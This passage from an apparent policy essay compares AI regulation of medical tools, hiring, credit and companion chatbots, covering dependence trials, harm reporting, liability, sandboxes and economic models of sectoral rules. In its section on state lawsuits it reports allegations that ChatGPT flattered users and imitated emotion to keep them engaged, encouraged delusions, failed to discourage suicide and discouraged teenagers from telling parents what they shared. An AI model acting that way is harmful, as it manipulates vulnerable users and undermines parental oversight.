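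Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a longer trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether participants used text or voice, but participants decided how long to talk. At the end, those who had used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Heavy use may have caused this, or people who were becoming isolated may have talked to the chatbot more. The trial lacked a group without a chatbot, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

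Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing for dependence. They randomly assigned more than 3,500 people to versions of a language model adjusted to seek a relationship with the user to varying degrees. Over a month, participants enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet grew more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Addiction researchers regard this separation between liking something and wanting it as a warning sign. The month of use had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological or social health.

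The trials concern average users and can't detect rare, serious harm. If ten users in every 100,000 came to serious harm in a month, a trial with 3,500 participants would include about a third of a case on average. Researchers also watch participants more closely than an app's maker watches its customers, and they may exclude people at risk. Evidence about the worst outcomes therefore comes mainly from individual cases, including those behind the lawsuits against Character.AI.

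### What eight attorneys general allege

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states allege that ChatGPT has assisted with or failed to discourage violence and suicide, encouraged delusions, and given dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also allege that OpenAI made the chatbot flatter users and imitate human emotion to keep them engaged. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have shared with it.

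The states have yet to prove these allegations. OpenAI replied that it has safeguards for teenagers and will keep improving them. It said teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. A small group could still be at risk even if the average is low. If one teenager in a hundred talked to the chatbot for five hours a day, that would add only three minutes to the average.

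OpenAI sells ChatGPT for general use, but the alleged harms include several that the rules for doctors, therapists and financial advisers are meant to prevent. Leakage would produce this pattern, but the pattern is not evidence that strict rules caused it, because people would ask a free and capable chatbot medical questions under any rules.

The states could win without showing how common the harm is. Their suits rest mainly on consumer protection law, which generally requires a state to prove that a company misled people, but not how many were hurt. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, stronger protections for users, civil penalties and damages. The suits could still produce evidence of how common the harm is if OpenAI has to hand over internal records.

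Florida, which is not among the eight states, had sued on 1 June, and its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Newsroom America's *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation* (2026) reports a Texas suit too, though its only source is a newsletter.

Suits like these can be expensive for a company, but they take years. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. Dozens of those states had sued in October 2023, when Instagram was 13 years old. A child who joined Instagram in its first year could have grown up before the settlement required any changes.

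### Who has to report harm

A failed rule can look like a success if harm moves to a product that the regulator monitors less closely. In the break-even example, suppose the regulator learns of every harm from the app but only one in ten from the chatbot. If half of the uses move to the chatbot, the number of harms the regulator knows about falls from 40 to five, while the actual number rises from 40 to 50.

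American law creates a gap of this kind. The maker of a medical device must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or within five working days if it must act to prevent a serious danger to the public. Hospitals must also report such deaths. The maker of a companion app or general chatbot has no comparable national duty. From July 2027, California's law on companion chatbots will require annual reports on how often a company referred users to crisis services and how it handles talk of suicide, but these reports will not count users who came to harm.

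Voluntary reporting is a poor substitute for compulsory reporting. In 1986, when hospitals could choose whether to report device problems, the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of those problems reached the FDA. Congress made reporting by hospitals compulsory in 1990. For many consumer apps, reporting is still voluntary, much as it was for hospital devices before that law.

Compulsory reporting also has limits, and AI makes them worse. Software that overlooks a tumour appears to be working normally, and when the patient falls ill months later, nobody may connect the illness to the software's error. Boris Babic and colleagues studied the reports for about 950 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 2010 and 2023, and judged the system inadequate for assessing their safety. The reports also omit how many times people used a device, so researchers can't calculate a harm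 rate from them alone. Harm is therefore measured better in regulated sectors than in unregulated ones, but still not well.

Health software outside device regulation can do harm that nobody is required to report. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. It used past spending to estimate need, and because the health system had spent less on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers found the problem because a hospital had given them its records.

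Outsiders can see much more about credit decisions than about hiring decisions. American mortgage lenders have to publish data on individual applications, including the applicant's race and whether the lender approved the loan. Employers don't have to publish anything similar about the people they reject, so an applicant who suspects a hiring tool is biased can rarely compare their result with other applicants' results.

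Researchers studying chatbots depend on lawsuits, journalists and what companies choose to disclose. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, or over a million of its more than 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate shows that a company can count such conversations, but it does not measure how many people the chatbot helped or harmed.

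Regulators have had to ask for information company by company. The Federal Trade Commission ordered seven firms in September 2025 to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. In June 2026, several states subpoenaed OpenAI about user safety, according to Fortune (2026). These inquiries usually start after someone has been hurt and don't produce regular statistics.

### When uneven rules reduce harm

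The break-even calculation treats every serious harm as equally bad, which favours the critics of uneven rules. A missed cancer can kill, and a wrongly refused mortgage can set a family back for years, while many people who rely too much on a chatbot can recover by using it less. If each harm from the chatbot were a quarter as serious as one from the app, its ten harms per 100,000 uses would count as 2.5, and total harm would fall even if every user moved to the chatbot. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's work on regulating new technologies also gives great weight to whether people can undo the damage. Consumer harm is not always milder, and suicide is an obvious exception.

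Consent is another reason to treat the sectors differently. Patients can't inspect the software that reads their scans, and job applicants seldom know which tool ranked them. An adult who uses a companion app has at least chosen it and can delete it. This argument is weaker for children, and Kirk's trial weakens it even for adults, because people who keep returning to something they enjoy less are choosing less freely than they seem to.

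Free chatbots also reach people who have no doctor. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) says people in underserved rural communities send ChatGPT nearly 600,000 health messages a week. For these users, the realistic alternative may be a search engine, a stranger on social media or nothing. A later KFF poll found that Americans cite cost and the lack of a provider about as often as reasons for using social media for health information as they do for using AI. A rule that made chatbots refuse medical questions could send some of these users to social media.

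As further evidence on access, OpenAI says that seven in ten health conversations happen outside normal clinic hours. That is only slightly more than would be expected if people asked at random times while awake. A clinic open from nine to five on weekdays covers 40 of the roughly 112 waking hours in a week, so about 64% of questions would come when it was closed. Round-the-clock answers are still useful to a parent with a feverish child at midnight.

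Among Americans who use chatbots for health, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful and only 5% call it unhelpful, according to Kikuchi and colleagues. These ratings don't show that the advice was right, since users may also find a falsely reassuring answer helpful.

Even if these arguments justify lighter rules for companion apps, they give little support to having no injury reports at all, because such reports would help establish whether consumer harm is mild and rare.

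### Who bears the loss

The settings differ in who suffers first, who else may have to pay, and whether anyone else finds out.

| Setting | Who is hurt first | Who else may pay | How others find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tool | Patient | Manufacturer, hospital or doctor | Compulsory reports of deaths and serious injuries |
| Credit model | Borrower who is refused or overcharged | Lender | Written reasons for refusal; public data on mortgages |
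| Hiring tool | Rejected applicant | Employer, and possibly the vendor | Discrimination complaints, if applicants suspect the tool |
| Health or money advice from a general chatbot | User | The chatbot's maker, if a lawsuit succeeds | Complaints, lawsuits and news reports |
| AI companion | User and family | The app's maker, if it can still pay | Complaints, lawsuits and news reports |

Users who move from a regulated service to a chatbot can lose protection even if the advice is equally good. In Britain, a customer who loses money through bad advice from an authorised financial adviser can complain to an ombudsman and may receive compensation. The Financial Conduct Authority has warned that general chatbots are not regulated for financial advice, according to AI Directory, so those protections don't cover a chatbot's mistakes. Someone who loses £5,000 on a bad tip may recover it if the tip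 came from an authorised adviser, but would have to sue the maker if it came from a chatbot.

The losses also fall unevenly. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 48% of upper-income Americans used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income ones. But poorer users more often turn to a chatbot because they can't get care. Among people in KFF's survey who used chatbots for health, 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000 gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, compared with 19% of all users. Someone without insurance may have to act on an answer that a well-insured professional could check with a doctor the next day.

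Young adults have the least protection of this kind. In KFF's poll, 38% of people under 30 who had used AI for health said they had turned to it largely because they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. About one in six adults under 30 had used AI for mental health advice and not followed up with a professional. They stand to gain the most from a good chatbot, but they may have no clinician to notice if it gives bad advice.

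## Rule designs that would change the direction of investment

Uneven rules can leave some users with little protection, but giving every AI product the same rules wouldn't necessarily help them. Some products could do far more damage than others, and nobody knows at launch how harmful a new one will be. Economists have modelled both problems, and their results support some kinds of uneven regulation.

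### When strict rules should cover only some sectors

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy where every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case the damage grows with its capabilities and some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In this model, society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least damage. When the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly, because the damage it could do also grows faster.

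Left alone, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The government can correct this with a tax on using the technology, if it sets a separate rate for each sector:

tax = yearly chance of disaster × chance that the sector can't switch back × present value of the damage companies don't pay for

In the paper's illustrative example, the yearly chance of disaster starts at 1%, and the chance that a sector can't switch back is 50%. Companies would owe about 71% of their output in tax if they ignored yearly damage worth twice their output, and under 4% if they ignored yearly damage worth a tenth of their output.

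A single tax rate for all sectors would slow adoption but couldn't change which sectors adopt first. Those would still be the sectors whose companies bear the least damage themselves, and they may be the most dangerous for everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. If the government can't set a separate tax for each sector, it can still improve on no regulation by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a disaster looks unlikely.

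This supports stricter rules for diagnosis than for video games, but not necessarily the present gap between medical tools and companion apps. The ideal tax depends on the damage companies don't pay for, which may be small even where total damage is large. A company that sells to hospitals has to deal with lawsuits, recalls and expert customers, while a companion app's maker may go bankrupt before it compensates anyone it harmed. The app could therefore deserve the higher tax even if a diagnostic error does more damage. To set such taxes, regulators would need detailed estimates of harm in each sector, which they rarely have.

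### Learning by waiting or by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger equally fast however many sectors use the technology, so it can learn by waiting. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, assumes instead that harm is discovered only through use. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. If half the economy uses it for a period and no harm appears, that chance falls to about 11%, whereas it stays at 20% if a regulator bans the technology.

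Gans compares four policies in a model with two competing technologies and two periods. Liability does at least as well as a tax, a tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on use does better than a ban on research. Liability has the advantage because Gans assumes that regulators can tax or ban a technology only after its harm is known, while companies that expect to pay for harm also take undiscovered dangers into account.

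Bans do badly partly because they prevent improvement. In the model, a harmful technology's benefits outweigh its damage only after two steps of progress. If the damage were so large that two steps weren't enough, the case for a ban would be much stronger.

Gans's assumption about learning fits companions better than diagnostic tools. A developer can test a diagnostic tool on stored scans before any patient depends on it, so a ban on sales doesn't stop the developer from learning. Dependence on a companion develops over months, and small trials miss rare harm. This difference would justify requiring approval for diagnostic tools and relying on liability for companions, which is roughly the current arrangement in the United States.

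But liability works badly when companies can't pay. Suppose a startup with $10 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the startup expects to pay only $100,000, because bankruptcy protects it from the rest. Gans limits what companies pay to the value their product creates, but that may be much more than a startup's assets.

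Harm that is hard to trace has the same effect. If only one victim in ten can prove what caused the injury, even a rich company pays for only a tenth of the harm. Regulators have this problem with medical software too. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, explains that a gradual decline in a model's accuracy isn't a reportable event, so it doesn't appear in the FDA's database.

Lawmakers could make the supplier of the underlying model share the liability, since it can usually afford to pay. Gans assumes that both a technology's provider and its user are liable, but concedes that courts might hold only one of them liable. However, similar lawsuits against suppliers led DuPont to stop supplying implant makers. Lawmakers could also make insurance compulsory, though insurers would have to price harm that nobody has measured well.

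*Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes a different objection, that uncertain liability paralyses companies while clear rules reassure them. In Gans's model, companies don't know whether their product is harmful, but they know what they would pay if it were. Real companies can't predict what a jury will award, so possible lawsuits may deter careful developers as well as reckless ones.

A limit on the number of users would allow some learning about a product's harms while containing the damage. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that a fixed tax combined with a hard limit on use is the best policy for a regulator who doesn't know how companies learn about harm. The regulator can raise the limit as it becomes more confident the product is safe. For example, a new AI companion might be limited to 50,000 users at first, with more allowed if few of them come to harm. The drawback is that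 a company with a good product would have to turn people away.

### What each change is worth to a developer

In the earlier worked example, the medical tool was worth $1.1 million under the full approval burden, and the companion app was worth $47.0 million. The table applies several possible reforms to the medical tool. The sizes of the reforms are invented, but the table shows which part of the project's value each one changes.

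| Change to the rules | What it affects | Value of the medical tool ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.1 |
| Approval costs $5 million instead of $10 million | Approval cost | 6.1 |
| Chance of approval rises from 60% to 80% | Approval risk | 11.4 |
| Limited sales during the two-year wait, at a quarter of the full margin | Delay | 13.3 |
| Approval takes one year instead of two | Delay | 14.7 |
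| Easier updates keep the tool on sale for two more years | Later margins | 15.6 |
| Insurers pay more, raising the yearly margin from $30 million to $45 million | All margins | 16.6 |
| One-year wait, 80% chance of approval and easier updates together | Delay, risk and later margins | 49.0 |

No single reform makes the medical tool worth more than the companion, but all three combined do, as the last row shows. Their separate effects sum to $38.5 million, but together they add $47.9 million, because an extra year of sales is worth more when approval is more likely.

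Liability would instead reduce the companion app's value. It would have to cost the developer about $13.7 million a year, more than two-thirds of the app's margin, to bring that value down to the medical tool's, which would still be only $1.1 million.

### Faster approval and easier updates

Germany has had a form of staged approval for health apps since 2020. Its medical device regulator decides on an application within three months and can list a low-risk app for a trial year while the maker gathers evidence that it helps patients. Public insurers pay for the app during that year, and they have paid for some apps that never proved a benefit. It is unclear how many of the listed apps would have existed without the scheme. The best guide to the effect of shorter delays is still the estimate from cancer drugs that saving a year raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

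Makers of AI devices also lose time after approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that changes to a device generally require a further submission. In 2022 Congress authorized an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker's original application describes future changes and the tests each must pass, and the maker can then make those changes without applying again.

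Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original. Its developers also had to keep patients whose data was used for training out of the final test.

Few companies have taken up the option. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy, puts the share at 10.2% of new clearances by 2025, so use may be growing.

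A plan covers only changes the maker can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* points out that makers of innovative AI often can't foresee what changes they will make. A startup that rents a language model, for instance, doesn't know what its supplier will release next year. The EU's AI Act also exempts planned changes from a new assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail a plan needs. The main drawback of these plans is that regulators rely on the maker's own tests for each update.

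### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests a product on a limited number of customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one for financial technology. By mid-2019, 375 companies had applied and the FCA had accepted 118. Each accepted company had about six months to test its product and a case officer to explain the rules.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, compared companies that had entered the sandbox with companies that would enter later. Entry increased the capital companies raised by about 15%, or $700,000, over the next two years. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1%. The gains were larger for young and small companies and smaller for those whose chief executive had a background in financial law. This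 pattern makes sense if the sandbox helps mainly by explaining the rules and reassuring investors.

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) studied the same sandbox and found no such gain. Participants raised money more often than similar companies, but they had already done so before they entered. The 38 participants in the funding comparison raised money in 19.6% of quarters before entry and 16.2% afterwards. This suggests that the FCA chose companies that were already stronger, and that the sandbox didn't strengthen them further.

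The two studies used different statistical controls and small samples. Cornelli and colleagues' main sample had only 56 companies, and they acknowledge that entry wasn't random. Their result is plausible but far from settled.

Hellmann and colleagues did find that other startups benefited. After a company entered the sandbox, more startups appeared in its industry within two to three quarters, and more of them raised money after a year. Other companies may have copied solutions that the regulator had already accepted. Such copying would affect the direction of investment more than helping a few participants would. But the effect was statistically significant in only a few of the quarters tested before and after each entry, so some of it may be chance.

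The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes for AI. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that there is little research on whether sandboxes work and that only participants receive direct help. The main cost of a sandbox is staff time. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority accepted about 25 companies in each round of its sandbox, and an AI sandbox of that size would reach only a small part of the market.

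### Payment for approved tools

Insurers can make a regulated product more attractive to develop by paying for its use, without weakening the tests it must pass, as Medicare did for HeartFlow's heart-scan software. By mid-2024, Medicare had assigned payment to only about ten AI devices, according to trade reporting cited by IntuitionLabs. If AI developers respond to expected revenue as drug companies do, a 50% increase in that revenue would bring roughly 10% to 50% more products.

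The main risk is that insurers pay for tools that don't improve anyone's health. Developers may also design products to fit whatever category qualifies for payment, as drug companies did when they subdivided diseases to obtain orphan-drug incentives.

### Liability for consumer products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will make it easier to sue over software by treating it as a product. Victims can claim for medically recognised psychological harm without proving negligence. A court can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or causal link is likely. This should help with harm that is hard to trace, though the maker of an AI companion could still be unable to pay damages.

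There is no evidence yet on how the directive affects AI products. Hellmann and colleagues cite a 1993 study of American manufacturers by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore as showing that lower liability can increase innovation, but the study found effects in both directions. Low to moderate liability costs were associated with more product research, probably because companies worked on safer designs, and very high costs were associated with less. Stricter liability might therefore lead to safer companions before it reduces their number. The main drawback is that lawsuits are slow and their outcomes are hard to predict.

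### Rules based on what a product does

A rule that depends on what a product does is harder to avoid than one that depends on what its maker claims. Colorado's new law on automated decisions takes this approach, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027, so its impact on investment is still unknown.

In medicine, a function-based rule could push developers toward companions if approval stayed as slow and costly as it is now. Suppose the developer in the worked example could drop its medical claims, launch at once and still earn $25 million a year. The repositioned tool would be worth $63.8 million, and the developer would prefer it to the companion. If the rule required approval for that tool, its value would fall to $1.1 million or less, and the developer would build the companion. To avoid this, legislators who close the wellness exemption would also need to make approval cheaper or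 faster, or apply similar rules to companions.

General-purpose chatbots are the hardest case, because they give medical advice without being sold for it. If the rule covered any product that answers health questions, ChatGPT would need approval or would have to refuse those questions. A threshold based on the number of health conversations would narrow the rule so that it covered ChatGPT but exempted a small wellness app. A threshold based on the share of messages about health, such as more than 10%, might do the opposite, even though ChatGPT handles far more health questions in total.

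### Why weak rules on specialists can backfire

Most sector rules apply to the company that adapts an AI model for a particular use, and few apply to the company that built it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can make products less safe. In the paper's economic model, a generalist company develops an AI model and invests in its safety. A specialist company then adapts it, adds further safety work, and shares the revenue with the generalist. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before.

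Suppose the two companies have equal costs and split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches 0.5. If a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, which it already exceeds, the generalist can stop investing in safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.4 alone or give up the product. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the generalist's profit rises, and the specialist loses almost four-fifths of its profit. With these figures, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety.

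The specialist's loss matters for the direction of investment because it would give a medical startup in that position a strong reason to leave, even though the rule appeared to add no new requirements.

Regulating both companies can avoid this. If the generalist must contribute at least 0.5 to the product's safety and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. Both would have preferred this outcome even without regulation, but neither could trust the other to do its share.

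The finding that a rule can backfire depends on customers noticing safety and paying for it, which hospitals are more likely to do than users of companion apps. A large model developer also serves many kinds of customer, so one sector's rule may not lead it to reduce its safety work. Backfiring is less likely with medical approval, which probably demands more safety than developers would otherwise provide. It is more plausible with light rules that cover companion apps but not the companies supplying their models.

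### Levelling up or levelling down

Legislators could also narrow the gap by making consumer rules stricter or medical rules looser. The best argument for stricter consumer rules is that they would make leaving a regulated product safer. If a consumer rule halved the chatbot's harm rate in the earlier break-even example, 80% of the health app's uses, rather than 40%, could move to the chatbot before total harm rose.

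Stricter consumer rules may not produce more diagnostic tools, since the staff and companies that left companion apps have mostly gone on to work on other consumer products or general assistants. Stricter rules could also force small apps that some adults value to close.

Supporters of looser medical rules emphasise the benefits patients miss while they wait. In *Regulating AI*, the economist Jason Furman sees enormous potential for AI in health and lists greater flexibility as one of many reasons the United States is ahead of Europe in AI. When the FDA moved some devices into less strict categories, more companies entered those markets.

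Looser rules could also reduce demand, because hospitals rely on approval to tell good tools from bad ones. If distrust cut the medical tool's yearly margin from $30 million to below $20 million, the developer in the worked example would choose the companion even with no medical rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes the stronger claim that investment flows toward regulated markets. Medical AI does attract more money than entertainment AI, but the size of health-care budgets is a simpler explanation than regulation.

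Regulators can also shorten some delays, such as the administrative stages of European device certification, without testing products less. In the United States, the FDA could publish what evidence it expects for a generative therapy chatbot, so that a company like Woebot would know which trial to run before spending investors' money.
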